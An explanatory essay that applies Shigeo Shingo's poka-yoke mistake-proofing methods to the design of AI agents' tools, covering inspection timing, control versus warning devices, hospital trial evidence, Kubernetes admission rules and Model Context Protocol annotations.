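# Poka-yoke in lean manufacturing and the design of tools for AI agents

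## What poka-yoke is and how an agent's tool call works

Poka-yoke (pronounced POH-kah YOH-keh) is the Japanese name for mistake-proofing, the use of process features that prevent an error or make it obvious at once. For example, a 3.5-inch diskette is not square, so it will not go in sideways, and the drive stops it unless the corner with the angled edge is at the front right. Users therefore need no training or warning label to insert it correctly. The term comes from Shigeo Shingo (1909–1990), a Japanese industrial engineer and consultant who taught courses at Toyota from 1955 and built a system of quality control around such devices in the 1960s. The practice is older than the term. John Grout, in *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a chapter on reducing errors in health care, traces it back at least to 1853, when Elisha Otis rode an elevator above a New York crowd and had an assistant cut the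 cable to show that the brake would stop his fall.

Developers of AI agents have since taken up the idea. An agent here is a language model (a program that generates text) running in a loop in which it can send requests to other software, such as to look up an order, edit a file, or delete a database record. Some of those requests are wrong. The designers of that software have to decide which checks should reject a wrong request and which should only flag it, and they need to know which wrong requests will get past each kind of check.

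### From fool-proofing to mistake-proofing

Shingo first called his devices *baka-yoke*, "fool-proofing". Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo* (2024) reprints his account of why he dropped the word. Around 1963, Arakawa Auto Body installed a device that kept workers from spot-welding seat parts backwards. A department head told a part-time employee that the fool-proofing was there because workers sometimes mixed up left- and right-hand parts. She burst into tears, asked "Have I really been such a fool?" and stayed home the next day. The department head visited her and eventually persuaded her that anybody can make an inadvertent mistake. When Shingo heard the story, he replaced *baka* (fool) with *poka* (a slip anyone can make); *yoke* means to prevent or avoid. There are other versions, including one in Hamilton's *Mistake-Proofing Mistakes* (2020) in which Shingo chides managers at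 Panasonic, but Shingo's own book places the episode at Arakawa.

The new name fitted Shingo's view of where errors come from. He wrote that a supervisor who warns workers to pay more attention is asking them to work "as if they possessed divine infallibility". Grout makes a related point using the psychologist Donald Norman's distinction between knowledge in the head, which people must remember, and knowledge in the world, which the workplace supplies when they need it. Retraining puts knowledge in the head, and the gains fade once the retraining stops. Telling an agent in its instructions to be careful with deletions seems similar to the supervisor's warning. It may make mistaken deletions rarer, but it can't block one that the agent attempts.

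Shingo also distinguished errors from defects. An error is a wrong action, and a defect is the bad result it causes. He believed that workers will always make errors, but that defects "are the results of neglecting those errors". *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, by Grout and Downs, quotes this line from his 1986 book. (ZQC is Zero Quality Control, his name for the whole system.) There is usually at least a short interval between the action and the result, and a check during that interval can prevent the defect. For an agent, the error is the wrong call and the defect is the wrongly changed data or system. If an agent asks to delete the wrong customer's record and the database refuses, the agent has made an error but caused no defect.

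### The spring dish and the weld nut

One of Shingo's early cases was a small switch with two push buttons and a spring under each. Workers sometimes left a spring out, and customers complained. The remedy was to count two springs from the bin into a dish before assembling each switch. After assembly, the worker looked at the dish. If a spring was still there, the switch was missing one, and the worker put it in immediately. The check took only a glance, so the worker could do it on every switch.

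Baudin (2014), in *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection*, denies that the dish is mistake-proofing, because it adds a handling step, does not physically stop anyone from omitting a spring, and does not force the worker to look. A new operator, or one struggling to keep pace with the line, is likely to skip it. Baudin would prefer a whisker hung over the line that only a switch of full height could trip. The objection is strong, because the dish is empty both when a worker has installed every spring from it and when a worker has taken springs straight from the bin. The dish still counts as poka-yoke under the broader definition, which includes devices that make an error obvious, but it helps only if the worker uses it.

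General Motors had a harder problem because the operator couldn't see the error. A machine welded nuts to sheet-metal panels, and the nuts fed in automatically underneath. When the feed jammed, the machine cycled anyway and welded nothing. Sometimes nobody noticed until the car was together and a worker found no nut for a bolt to go into. GM's engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that holds the nut and ran an insulated wire through it, so that the wire touched only the nut. The machine now completes its cycle only when current flows, which requires a nut to be in place, so the operator doesn't have to check or remember anything. The wire only detects metal, though, so a nut with the wrong thread would presumably pass.

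### When to inspect, how to sense, how to respond

A designer working in Shingo's system makes three choices, and each leaves the other two open.

Types of inspection differ in their timing. Source inspection checks the conditions or the action before a defect can result. Informative inspection checks the result soon after the work and feeds the finding back so that someone can correct the process. The worker can inspect their own output (a self-check), or the next station can inspect it (a successive check). Grout and Downs prefer the self-check where possible because the feedback arrives sooner. Judgment inspection, which Shingo cautioned against, sorts good results from bad at the end without correcting the process.

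The designer also has to settle how the device will sense an error:

- A contact device checks shape or other attributes. EMS Strategies' *Mistake Proofing Overview* includes the example of guide pins that keep a product from sitting in the wrong position. A light beam can do the same job without touching anything.
- A fixed-value device checks for a set number of items or repetitions. In Reliable Plant's *Poka-Yoke Explained*, an operator who must install six bolts works from a bin that holds exactly six, so a leftover bolt means an empty hole.
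- A motion-step device checks that the required steps happen in the required order. The example from Reliable Plant is a proximity switch that opens only after the operator has loaded all the components in the correct sequence.

Poka-yoke devices also differ in how they respond to an error. A control device stops the operation until someone clears the error. A warning device signals the error but lets the operation continue, so designers usually prefer control devices where they can use them.

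In these terms, the spring dish is an informative self-check that senses by fixed value and only warns. The weld electrode is a source inspection that senses by contact and controls. Other combinations would work too. If GM had wired the same circuit to a lamp, it would have been a contact device that warns. Putting the dish on a pressure switch that stopped the conveyor while a spring remained in the dish would turn Shingo's count into a control.

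Most such devices are cheap. Of the 112 that Shingo collected in *Zero Quality Control*, the majority cost less than $100. He argued that inspection this cheap can cover every item, whereas sampling lets some defects through by design. Grout and Downs compare his method, where it inspects results after the work, with the statistical process control he wanted it to replace. They conclude that it is a special case of the statistical method for defects in attributes, such as a part that is either there or missing, and that it is less effective for defects that come from variation in a measurement, such as a shaft ground slightly too thick.

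### A tool call from start to finish

Software engineers borrowed the method long before there were agents. In *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection*, Robinson (1997) applied it at Hewlett-Packard to a desktop program that had to run in twelve locales or languages. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, applies the term to agents' tools. "Poka-yoke your tools," they advised. "Change the arguments so that it is harder to make mistakes." As an example, they described changing a tool to accept only absolute file paths.

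Following a single call is the easiest way to see what an argument is and where it could be checked. Suppose a travel company gives its agent a tool named `book_flight`.

A developer first writes a definition of the tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts (here an origin, a destination and a date). The harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, sends this definition to the model together with the user's message. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the definition goes into the system message, the standing instructions in the model's input, in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never receives the tool's code, only the schema and, later, the results.

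The user now asks for a flight from Boston to San Jose on 12 March. In place of an ordinary answer the model writes a tool call, a structured request that other software will check and carry out. It consists of the tool's name, an identifier, and the arguments as named fields:

`{"origin": "Boston", "destination": "San Jose", "date": "2027-03-12"}`

Then the model stops generating. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own," so at this point the tool call is only text and nobody has booked anything.

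The harness reads the name and arguments in the request, validates them, and passes them to the function that does the work. Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* describes much the same sequence for students. The function may run in the same program or on someone else's server. The service runs its own checks, books the seat and returns a result. The harness attaches the call's identifier to the result and adds it to the model's context, the text the model uses to write its next output. The model then either answers the user or writes another call. If it writes another call, the loop repeats.

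A rejected call travels back by the same route. Unlike GM's welding machine, which could only sit idle, a tool can return a reason when it refuses a call. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, and the *Tools* (2026) section of its specification gives a sample rejection for a flight date: "Invalid departure date: must be in the future." The message also includes the current date, so the model can correct the call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* states that Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times with corrections before it apologizes to the user.

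A designer could put a check at any of five points along this path.

| Where the check sits | What it can examine | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| In the tool's definition | Which arguments exist and which values they allow | Airport codes in place of city names |
| While the model writes the call | The form of the output, token by token (a token is a word or part of one) | The model cannot leave out the date |
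| In the harness, before it passes the call on | The arguments, and whether the user approves | The user sees the booking and confirms it |
| In the service, before it acts | The arguments against live data, permissions and business rules | The date is in the future and the flight has seats |
| After the service has acted | The result | The booking matches the request |

The first four are places for source inspection. A check at the fifth comes after the fact and counts as informative inspection only if the finding goes back to the model or the tool's developer.

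The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but only recommends that client applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. An application's developer also cannot always add a check between a tool request and its execution. Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the operation is usually complete before the application receives any record of it.

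### Slips and mistakes

San Jose is a city in California, and San José is the capital of Costa Rica. If the user meant Costa Rica and the agent books a flight to California, the service still accepts the call, because every field is present, the date is in the future, and the flight has seats. The call is valid but wrong, since it passes every validation check but doesn't do what the user wanted. Requiring airport codes would make the model choose between SJC and SJO, but validation would accept either code.

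Norman's division of human errors helps explain why calls like this are hard to catch. A slip is a right intention carried out wrongly, as when a cook means to heat the soup but turns on the wrong burner. A mistake is a wrong intention, even if it is executed perfectly. Grout holds that mistake-proofing works better on slips, because the designer has to know the correct intention well before the action. Grout even suggests that the method might now be called "slip-proofing" if Shingo's English translator had read Norman. The makers of the disk drive knew the one right way to insert a disk, but the makers of `book_flight` cannot know in advance which San Jose a customer will want.

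This limit is tolerable in medicine because most errors there are slips, according to *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, which recommends checklists against them. A language model's errors may not divide the same way. The terms also fit a model only loosely, because its "intention" can mean little more than the plan set out in its own text. Grout's condition still applies, though. If the designer can state beforehand what a correct call looks like (for example, it includes a date and the date is in the future), a device can test for it. Such a test can catch a missing argument or a garbled date.

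When the right answer depends on what the user wants, the check needs that information. The Model Context Protocol lets a server respond to a call by requesting more input, then complete the call once the answer arrives. The booking tool could prompt the customer to specify which San Jose they meant, provided its designer had noticed that there were two.

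## Deciding at what point to check an agent's action

Mistake-proofing a tool starts with listing the errors it permits. A manufacturing practitioner who discussed poka-yoke with Shingo in 1989 posted notes of the conversation under Baudin's *What Poka-Yoke Are And Are Not, And How To Sustain Them* (2015). According to those notes, the designer checks whether each action or item could be missing, misplaced or malformed.

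Suppose a company gives its agent a tool named `email_customers`, which takes a customer group, a message template and an optional attachment. The attachment could be missing, the message could go to the wrong group, or the greeting could still contain a placeholder instead of the customer's name. *Mistake-Proofing* (Chase and Stewart, 1995), a short book that extends Shingo's method to services, also lists work that nobody requested and work done in the wrong order as errors. For example, the agent might send the email when the user had only asked for a draft.

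The designer then decides where to check for each error.

| Error | Earliest useful check | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The attachment is missing | Before sending | A list of templates that require one |
| The greeting contains a placeholder | Before sending | The finished text of the message |
| The agent sends the same message twice | Before the second sending | A record of earlier sendings |
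| The message goes to the wrong group | Before sending | Knowledge of which group the user meant |
| The user only wanted a draft | Before sending | The user's request |
| The message confuses customers | After sending | Their replies |

Ordinary software can detect a missing attachment, a leftover placeholder or a repeated message. Catching a wrong recipient group or an unwanted email requires a person or a model with access to the user's request. Nobody can be sure that customers will understand the message until some of them have read it.

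### Checks after the action

An end-of-task audit, in which a person or another model accepts or rejects the finished work, is the agent counterpart of judgment inspection. By then, the agent has already sent any emails the task involved. Little, in *Informative Inspection and Daily Work*, describes the same problem in service businesses, where judgment inspection only lets a business make amends for bad service it has already delivered. If the company uses the audit's findings to fix an email template or rewrite a tool's description, the audit becomes informative inspection.

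Shingo's successive check, in which the next worker inspects the previous worker's output, corresponds to a review by another agent, or to a later step that fails if the earlier one went wrong. Chase and Stewart point out that this limits the damage to the work that has piled up between the two steps. If a reviewing agent reads each email as it goes out, one customer gets a bad message before the reviewer notices, but up to 500 do if it reads them in batches of 500. The next step can also catch an error without a separate reviewer. For example, when an agent writes a function and then runs a program that calls it, the program will crash if the function is missing.

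In a self-check, the agent tests its own work. A coding agent that edits a file and then runs the project's tests can find a defect before it does anything else. Grout and Downs prefer self-checks because of this speed. Chase and Stewart are more cautious, because they hold that people notice their own errors fairly well in routine work, where the discrepancy is usually visible, but notice their own bad decisions poorly. To catch a bad decision, a person has to know the correct outcome and be able to see whether it has happened.

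Asking a model whether it is sure about its last call probably has the same weakness. A test is better because it specifies the correct outcome independently, unless the agent wrote the test from the same misunderstanding as the code. For errors of judgment, Chase and Stewart recommend a check by someone else with a fresh perspective. A second agent running the same model on the same conversation may not provide much of one. A reviewer that sees only the user's request and the proposed call seems closer to what they recommend.

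### The gap between writing a call and running it

Shingo's followers place source inspection at slightly different points. Grout and Downs put it before the operation, to check whether the conditions for good work exist. Chase and Stewart put it immediately after a mistake, before the mistake causes a defect.

The two descriptions agree whenever a mistake and its effect are separate events. In one of Chase and Stewart's examples, a machinist puts a part into a jig backwards and the machine then cuts a notch in the wrong place. A sensor that checks the part's orientation between loading and cutting acts after the mistake but before the operation. An agent's tool call has the same structure. The model makes the mistake when it writes the wrong call, and the defect arises only when other software executes the call, so a check between the two is source inspection under either description.

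A check that runs before the model has written anything fits only the Grout and Downs version. For example, the harness might confirm at the start of a session that `email_customers` is connected to a test mailing list rather than the live one. This is worth doing, but it can't examine the tool call's arguments because the model hasn't written them yet.

Chase and Stewart add joint inspection to Shingo's types of inspection. In a joint inspection, both parties check the work as it changes hands. The usual example is a waiter who reads an order back to the customer. For an agent, the equivalent is a confirmation that shows the user what a tool call will do. If the confirmation for `book_flight` shows "San Jose, California", a customer who wanted San Jose, Costa Rica can object. Chase and Stewart think this is probably as much checking of employees' work as a business can expect from a customer,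 so it makes sense to save confirmations for the calls that need them.

### Inspecting before the point of no return

Chase and Stewart quote AT&T's 1-10-100 rule of thumb. A problem that takes one hour to fix on the spot may take ten if someone downstream catches it, and a hundred if it reaches a customer. One reason is that a faulty machine keeps producing defects until somebody stops it. Another is that later work builds on the defective part, so repairing it means taking a larger assembly apart. Both can happen with agents. An agent that has misread a customer list may keep relying on the misreading for the rest of the task, and its later steps may copy the error into invoices and reports.

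The rule applies only to errors that can be repaired. For actions that can't be undone, Chase and Stewart advise inspecting "prior to the point of no return", and give the examples of cutting a diamond and demolishing the wrong building. For an agent, sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file is a point of no return, because a later audit could find the mistake but not reverse it.

Checking a call before it executes is worth up to *p* × *q* × *L* per call, where *p* is the share of calls that contain a certain error, *q* is the share of those errors the check catches, and *L* is the extra cost of each error that nobody catches before execution. This ignores the cost of any good calls the check rejects. Suppose one call in 1,000 is wrong and the check catches half of the errors. If an error costs $10 to undo, the check is worth half a cent per call, so only an automatic check makes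 sense. If an error causes a permanent loss of $10,000, the check is worth $5 per call, and the company could afford to have a person look.

Designers can sometimes delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. If a mail server holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, a reviewer who finds an error during that time can still prevent the defect. The delay turns what would have been an inspection after the fact into a source inspection.

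### What a dry run adds

Decisions are harder to check than forms. Chase and Stewart see only two ways to check a decision. The checker can know the right answer beforehand, which is rare, or compare the result with the desired outcome, which may come too late. For irreversible decisions, they recommend a simulator, where the decision maker can try several options and see the results before touching the real system. Operators of refineries and nuclear power plants use such simulators.

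A dry run simulates a single tool. For example, the agent calls `email_customers` with a setting that makes it do everything except send. The tool looks up the group, fills in the template for each customer, and returns the list of recipients with a few finished messages. The agent or a person compares this preview with the request, then either makes the real call or corrects it. Checking the arguments alone could confirm that the group "inactive customers" exists, but the dry run might also show that it includes people who closed their accounts years ago.

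However, a preview can only show the effects that its programmer built into it. In the email example it wouldn't show that another system will open a support ticket for every reply. The data can also change between the dry run and the real call, so that a customer who unsubscribed in the meantime still gets the message if the tool reuses the old list. If the tool draws up a new list, the recipients are no longer quite the ones that somebody approved. (Tying an approval to a particular plan helps here, and belongs with the order of steps.)

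A dry run also can't show what the user intended. If the user meant customers in Georgia the country and the agent chose Georgia the state, the preview will accurately list customers in the state, and someone still has to notice that they are the wrong people. Like Shingo's dish of springs, a dry run makes an error visible, but it has no effect if the agent makes the real call without reading the preview.

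### Evidence from factories and hospitals

Advocates of poka-yoke credit it with helping a Matsushita washing-machine line reach zero defects a month while building 30,000 machines a month. Even if the count is right, we can't tell how much the devices contributed, because it comes from one line with no comparison. Bodek's *The Best Factory in the World* describes a visit to Matsushita's washing-machine plant in Shizuoka, where employees had invented many poka-yoke devices. But the plant also had quick die changes and a video screen in front of every assembler showing instructions and quality standards. During the visit, an operator found a defect and the entire line stopped for a few minutes. That would be consistent with a zero-defect record only if the record counts defects in machines that leave the line, excluding those caught earlier.

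Another Matsushita plant, the Mikuni washing-machine plant, used a different method. Shingo reports in *Implementing SMED* that its size defects fell from thirty a month to none after it adopted his procedure for changing tools faster.

The 112 devices that Shingo collected, most of them inexpensive, show that factories could guard against many kinds of error at little cost. But we can't learn from a collection of successes how many other devices failed, or how many defects the successful ones prevented. The company results that Chase and Stewart report have a similar problem. AT&T Power Systems, for instance, cut the defects in its outgoing products by 70% and raised the share of units that passed the first time from 87% to 95%. But it appears in their table because it won the Shingo Prize, which goes to companies with good results, and the judges look at more than mistake-proofing.

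Hospitals have produced better evidence, including randomized trials. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes one that tested two ways to keep doctors and other staff from entering electronic orders, such as prescriptions, for the wrong patient. The researchers randomly assigned staff to three groups. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to confirm. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. The third had no extra check. The alert cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing the details cut them by 41%.

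Both are source inspections, and both worked, though more than half of the wrong-patient orders apparently got past the stricter one. The result also may not apply to agents. Retyping a patient's details makes a clinician look at them again, but a model can copy the wrong patient's details from its context as easily as the right one's.

US guidance from 2016 recommended another hospital safeguard: record systems should let staff open only one patient's record at a time, because staff who switched between records after an interruption sometimes placed orders in the wrong one. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* why they removed this advice. A randomized trial and several weaker studies found that the limit did not reduce wrong-patient errors, and some providers got around it by using a colleague's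 login. A designer might reasonably assume that an agent would make fewer errors if it could load only one customer's data at a time, but that assumption would need to be tested.

Before-and-after studies often report larger effects. In *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions*, mislabeled specimens in one hospital's emergency department fell from 415 to 102 in the year after a change of procedure. The rate fell by 76% there and by 49% on the inpatient wards, where the same change was made. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the drop.

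### Shingo's quarrel with statistics

Statistical process control was the standard method when Shingo began. Inspectors measure a sample of parts at intervals, plot the results on a control chart, and look for a cause when a point falls outside the limits. Shingo first heard of statistical methods in 1951 and thought they were the best technique available. Baudin's *When to Use Statistics, One-Piece Flow, or Mistake-Proofing to Improve Quality* quotes him: "It took me 26 years to be completely free of its spell."

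Shingo objected that sampling lets defects through. He also objected that control charts are designed to keep defects at their current level, when the aim should be to eliminate them, and that feedback and correction came too slowly in practice. Chase and Stewart point out that a sample can support an estimate that 14 of the last 2,000 units were defective, but can't show that the 532nd was one of them unless that unit was in the sample. The evaluations that developers run on agents have the same limitation. A failure rate of 0.7% on test tasks helps a company decide whether to deploy an agent, but measuring that rate doesn't stop the agent from sending a particular bad email.

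Grout and Downs accept that checking every item probably gives faster feedback, but they doubt that it leads to faster correction, which depends on whether managers and workers are willing to change how they work. Shingo wrote that defects will never fall if workers don't change their methods after one occurs, so his complaint about slow correction may apply to his own system. I expect slow correction to be common with agents, since a harness can reject the same wrong call repeatedly without anyone reading the log.

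Cost also matters. In a later paper, Downs and Grout treated the self-check as a version of the np-chart, a control chart that tracks the number of defective items in samples of a fixed size. Their economic models showed that managers can't always make self-checks as cost-effective as other designs of the same chart. They also calculated how low the cost of source inspection must be for it to be worthwhile. For agents, the cost of a check depends mostly on whether it is automatic or done by a person. Validating every call automatically costs almost nothing, but few companies could pay someone to read every transcript, so sampling is still useful for human review.

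Baudin replies that Shingo and the statisticians were describing different kinds of factories. In an automotive machine shop, machines can typically hold tolerances ten times tighter than the parts require. Statistical methods there would mostly raise false alarms, and the remaining defects come from events such as a broken tool or a skipped step. In the die-casting shop next door, 20% of the transmission cases may leak, and Baudin considers poka-yoke a waste of time there until engineers have fixed the process. *The Role of Variation, Mistakes, and Complexity in Producing Nonconformities* (1995) supports part of Shingo's case, finding that conventional statistical methods are ineffective at controlling mistakes, as opposed to variation.

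Baudin derives an order of work from this. He recommends statistics and process engineering while between 30% and 3% of parts are defective. From 3% to 1%, he recommends detecting problems sooner, mainly by moving parts through the line one at a time. Mistake-proofing becomes the main tool only below about 1%, and it can reduce defects to around 15 per million. Baudin based these orders of magnitude on automotive parts companies. In *How One-Piece Flow Improves Quality*, Baudin (2025) restates the idea as two "tipping points" and says that the accompanying plot illustrates a concept and does not come from a dataset.

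### If the model itself is unreliable

Many agents would not meet Baudin's thresholds for mistake-proofing. Small error rates add up quickly over several steps. Baudin calculates that a process with five operations, each succeeding 95.5% of the time, yields only 79.4% good output. An agent with the same success rate per step would finish a 20-step task correctly about 40% of the time if it never corrected an error.

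But Baudin's condition is based on a distinction between variation, which a device can't remove, and discrete errors, which it can. Nearly all of an agent's failures are discrete, so the value of a check depends on whether it can detect them. An agent that leaves out a required field in 10% of its calls is very unreliable, but a simple check will catch every case. If the agent instead misunderstands the user in 10% of its calls, the same check will catch none of those errors, and the company would do better to improve the model or its instructions first.

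Retries can correct only the errors that a tool rejects. Suppose that an agent retries after each rejection, with the same odds every time. If 80% of its calls are right, 15% contain an error that the tool rejects, and 5% are valid but wrong, it ends with a right call 94% of the time (80/85) and a valid but wrong one 6% of the time (5/85). For a weaker model with 40% right, 45% rejected and 15% valid but wrong, retries raise the success rate from 40% to 73%, a larger gain than the stronger model gets. But the weaker model still ends with a wrong call 27% of the time, and the check catches none of these calls. A helpful error message would improve the odds on each retry, but the agent gets no message when the tool accepts a wrong call.

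One of Baudin's own cases may be an exception to the order of work. A semiconductor plant had a furnace that processed 200 wafers at a time, and each load was worth about $250,000. The process was far from capable, and engineers were still using statistical experiments to make it more consistent. About four times a year, an operator typed in the wrong program and destroyed the whole load. The plant spent $50,000 on a controller that prevented the furnace from running the wrong program, and it paid for itself almost immediately. Baudin concludes that the statistical work and the controller were complementary, because the plant was losing wafers to both process variation and operator error.

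The same reasoning applies to an agent that still makes many errors. Its developers can leave most of its reversible errors to better models and later review, and put a check before the few calls that could destroy something. The check needs a source for the right answer. The furnace controller communicated with a plant-wide computer system, which presumably held the right program for each load. A tool without such a record needs another source, such as the user.

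## Choosing whether to reject a call or only flag it

The semiconductor plant paid $50,000 for a controller that blocked the wrong program from running. A buzzer would have cost less, but a busy operator could have ignored it and lost the load. Shingo reserved warning devices for when an error does little harm, or when technical or economic obstacles make it extremely difficult to use a control device.

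Both situations arise with agents' tools. If an agent misspells a search query, the tool can return its best guess with a note, because the worst outcome is a wasted call. No schema can reject a reply to a customer for being tactless, so the tool may only be able to give the agent a reminder.

### Grout's ranking

In *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, Grout divides Shingo's two responses into four and ranks them from strongest to weakest. Forced control uses shape, size or electronics to make the wrong action impossible, as the diskette drive does. Shutdown stops the process when a device detects an error. A warning gives a visible or audible signal and lets the process continue. A sensory alert also lets it continue, and relies on a cue people can see, hear or feel. The stronger devices require less attention and leave less to the user's discretion. For a language model, warnings and sensory alerts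 are hard to tell apart, since both usually arrive as text.

The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* follows a similar order. It lists interlocks and other forcing functions among the stronger actions, checklists and reading an order back among the intermediate ones, and warnings, labels and double checks among the weaker ones. Neither ranking includes measured effects, but both place devices higher if they work when nobody is paying attention.

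Grout's second axis is timing. Prevention acts before the wrong action, and detection acts after it. It's easy to assume that warnings come afterwards and shutdowns come first, but either can come at either time. Grout describes a proposed telephone feature that would tell callers the local time at the other end before connecting them. That is a warning, and it comes early enough for the caller to hang up. Conversely, Quality Training Portal's *Shutdown Devices* includes devices that halt a process just after a failure. The `email_customers` tool could have any of these:

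| Response | Before the agent's send request takes effect | After it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forced control | The tool has no option for selecting every customer | The mail server discards any message that still contains a placeholder |
| Shutdown | The tool refuses a template with a missing attachment | The tool abandons the batch once 20 messages have bounced |
| Warning | A preview notes that there are 4,000 recipients | The result notes that 4,000 customers received the email |

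The response also doesn't depend on how the device senses the error. The same tool might look for leftover placeholders (a contact device), compare the number of recipients with a limit (a fixed-value device), or check that a preview came before the send request (a motion-step device). If any of these checks finds a problem, the tool could refuse to send the emails, or it could send them and add a note to the result.

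### A two-part test

Names such as "validation", "guardrail" and "safety check" don't tell a designer which response a tool will give. Two questions do:

1. Does the check run before the effect?
2. Does the effect still happen if the model ignores the signal?

A check rejects a call only if it runs before the call's effect and the model can't ignore its signal. The effect is the change that the call makes outside the conversation, such as a deleted row or a sent email. A model ignores a signal if it carries on as though none had arrived. If the check runs before the effect but the model can ignore the signal, the check is a warning that comes in time to help if something acts on it. If the check runs after the effect, it can't reject that call, but it may still block the next one.

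| Mechanism | Before the effect? | Effect still happens if the model ignores it? | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained generation (restricting the model's output to text that fits the schema) | Yes | No | Any valid but wrong call |
| Schema rejection | Yes | No | Any valid but wrong call |
| Failed precondition, such as "update only if the record is still at version 7" | Yes | No | A wrong update to a record that nobody else has changed |
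| Database constraint | Yes, before the database commits the change | No | Wrong data that satisfies the constraint |
| Permission denial | Yes | No | Wrong calls that the agent has permission to make |
| Optional dry run | Yes | Yes | Everything, if the agent skips it or misreads the preview |
| Deprecation notice | Usually | Yes, until the provider removes the feature | Every call that uses the old feature |
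| Audit log | Usually not | Yes | Every call |
| Alert | Usually not | Yes, unless it triggers a stop | At least the calls made before someone responds |

Whether a mechanism blocks an action depends on its configuration as well as its type. A database constraint can block the deletion of a customer who still has orders, but a developer can also set it to delete the orders along with the customer. A dry run becomes a control if the tool can't execute anything without one.

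Permission rules are the clearest example of rejecting calls. In Docker's agent software, a deny rule always blocks the call, even in the autonomous mode that lets nearly everything else run. Docker still calls its restricted mode "defense in depth against unwanted tool calls, not a security boundary", and recommends a sandbox to anyone who needs real isolation.

Deprecation notices only warn developers. The Model Context Protocol deprecated its logging feature in July 2026 but will keep it in the specification for at least twelve months, so developers who ignore the notice can keep using the feature for now.

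Documentation can fail in the same way. In April 2026 a customer of Railway, a cloud hosting company, asked for help after losing a database volume. In *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and pointed to a sentence in the API documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." The warning was accurate and available before the call, but it did not prevent the deletion.

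An error message doesn't prove that a tool rejected the call. The Model Context Protocol uses one error marker for invalid arguments, broken business rules and API failures. A call with invalid arguments normally has no effect, but when an API fails during a payment, the payment may have gone through before the connection dropped and the receipt was lost. An agent that treats both errors as rejections may retry and pay twice.

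### One Kubernetes rule with three responses

Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Before it accepts a change to the cluster, it can test the request against rules that an administrator has written. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* gives an example that limits a deployment to five replicas, which are identical copies of a program:

`object.spec.replicas <= 5`

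The administrator writes this rule in a policy and chooses the response in a separate object called a binding. Suppose an agent asks for eight replicas.

- With the action set to Deny, Kubernetes refuses the request and returns an error that quotes the failed rule.
- With Warn, Kubernetes accepts the request for eight replicas and sends a warning to the client that made it.
- With Audit, Kubernetes accepts the request and notes the violation in the audit record for that request.

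Deny, Warn and Audit all run the rule before the request takes effect, but only Deny leaves the cluster unchanged. An administrator can combine Warn with Audit but not with Deny, because the client would receive the same message twice. One policy can also have several bindings, so a company could deny oversized deployments in production and only warn about them in testing.

Whether a warning reaches the model depends on the software between the API and the model. According to the API reference for OKD, a version of Kubernetes, OKD sends warnings in an HTTP header, separate from the response body. A tool that passes only the body to the model would drop them, so the agent would see an ordinary success while the developer believed the agent was getting warnings.

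A separate setting, the failure policy, covers rules that are themselves broken. If the administrator writes `object.replicas` instead of `object.spec.replicas`, Kubernetes only warns about the mistake in the policy's status and still puts the policy into effect. The rule then produces an error every time it runs. Under the default failure policy, Fail, a binding set to Deny rejects every deployment the rule covers, including the correct ones. Under the alternative, Ignore, every deployment gets past this rule unchecked.

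For a tool that can destroy data, failing closed (rejecting calls when the check breaks) seems safer. Someone will quickly notice if every call fails, but a check that stops working without blocking calls could go unnoticed until an error gets through.

Even a working Deny rule has a narrow scope. The rule in the example checks requests to create or update deployments, but not requests to delete them. It would also accept a deployment with five replicas of the wrong program.

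### What a destructive hint does

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer attach annotations that describe what the tool does. Its schema reference defines four that bear on safety:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
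| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

By default, then, clients should assume the worst about a tool with no annotations. But marking a tool as destructive doesn't make the server check anything. If a server offers `delete_file` with `destructiveHint` set to true and the client ignores the hint, the call deletes the file just as it would have without the hint.

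The hint may also be false. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked during the original review how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The reviewers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and telling clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog points out that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete a user's files. The post says that annotations "aren't enforcement" and recommends network controls or sandboxing where a guarantee is necessary.

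Hints can still help other software decide what to block. The most common use is a confirmation prompt. For example, when a user asks for old files to be cleaned up, the client reads the hint on `delete_file` and lists the files for approval before running the call. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses hints to inform its approval decisions but relies on its sandbox for security.

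MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proxy that sits between agents and their tools and uses the hints to sort calls into read, write and destructive. Each category has its own permission, so an administrator can allow an agent to make only read calls. The proxy can then refuse a destructive call regardless of how the model responds.

However, MCPProxy treats a tool with no annotations as a write tool, and describes this as following the protocol's cautious defaults. The protocol's default for `destructiveHint` is true, so an unannotated tool should count as destructive. Under MCPProxy's mapping, an agent with permission to write but not to destroy could call an unannotated `delete_database`. According to the protocol's blog post, many servers ship without annotations, so this case is probably common.

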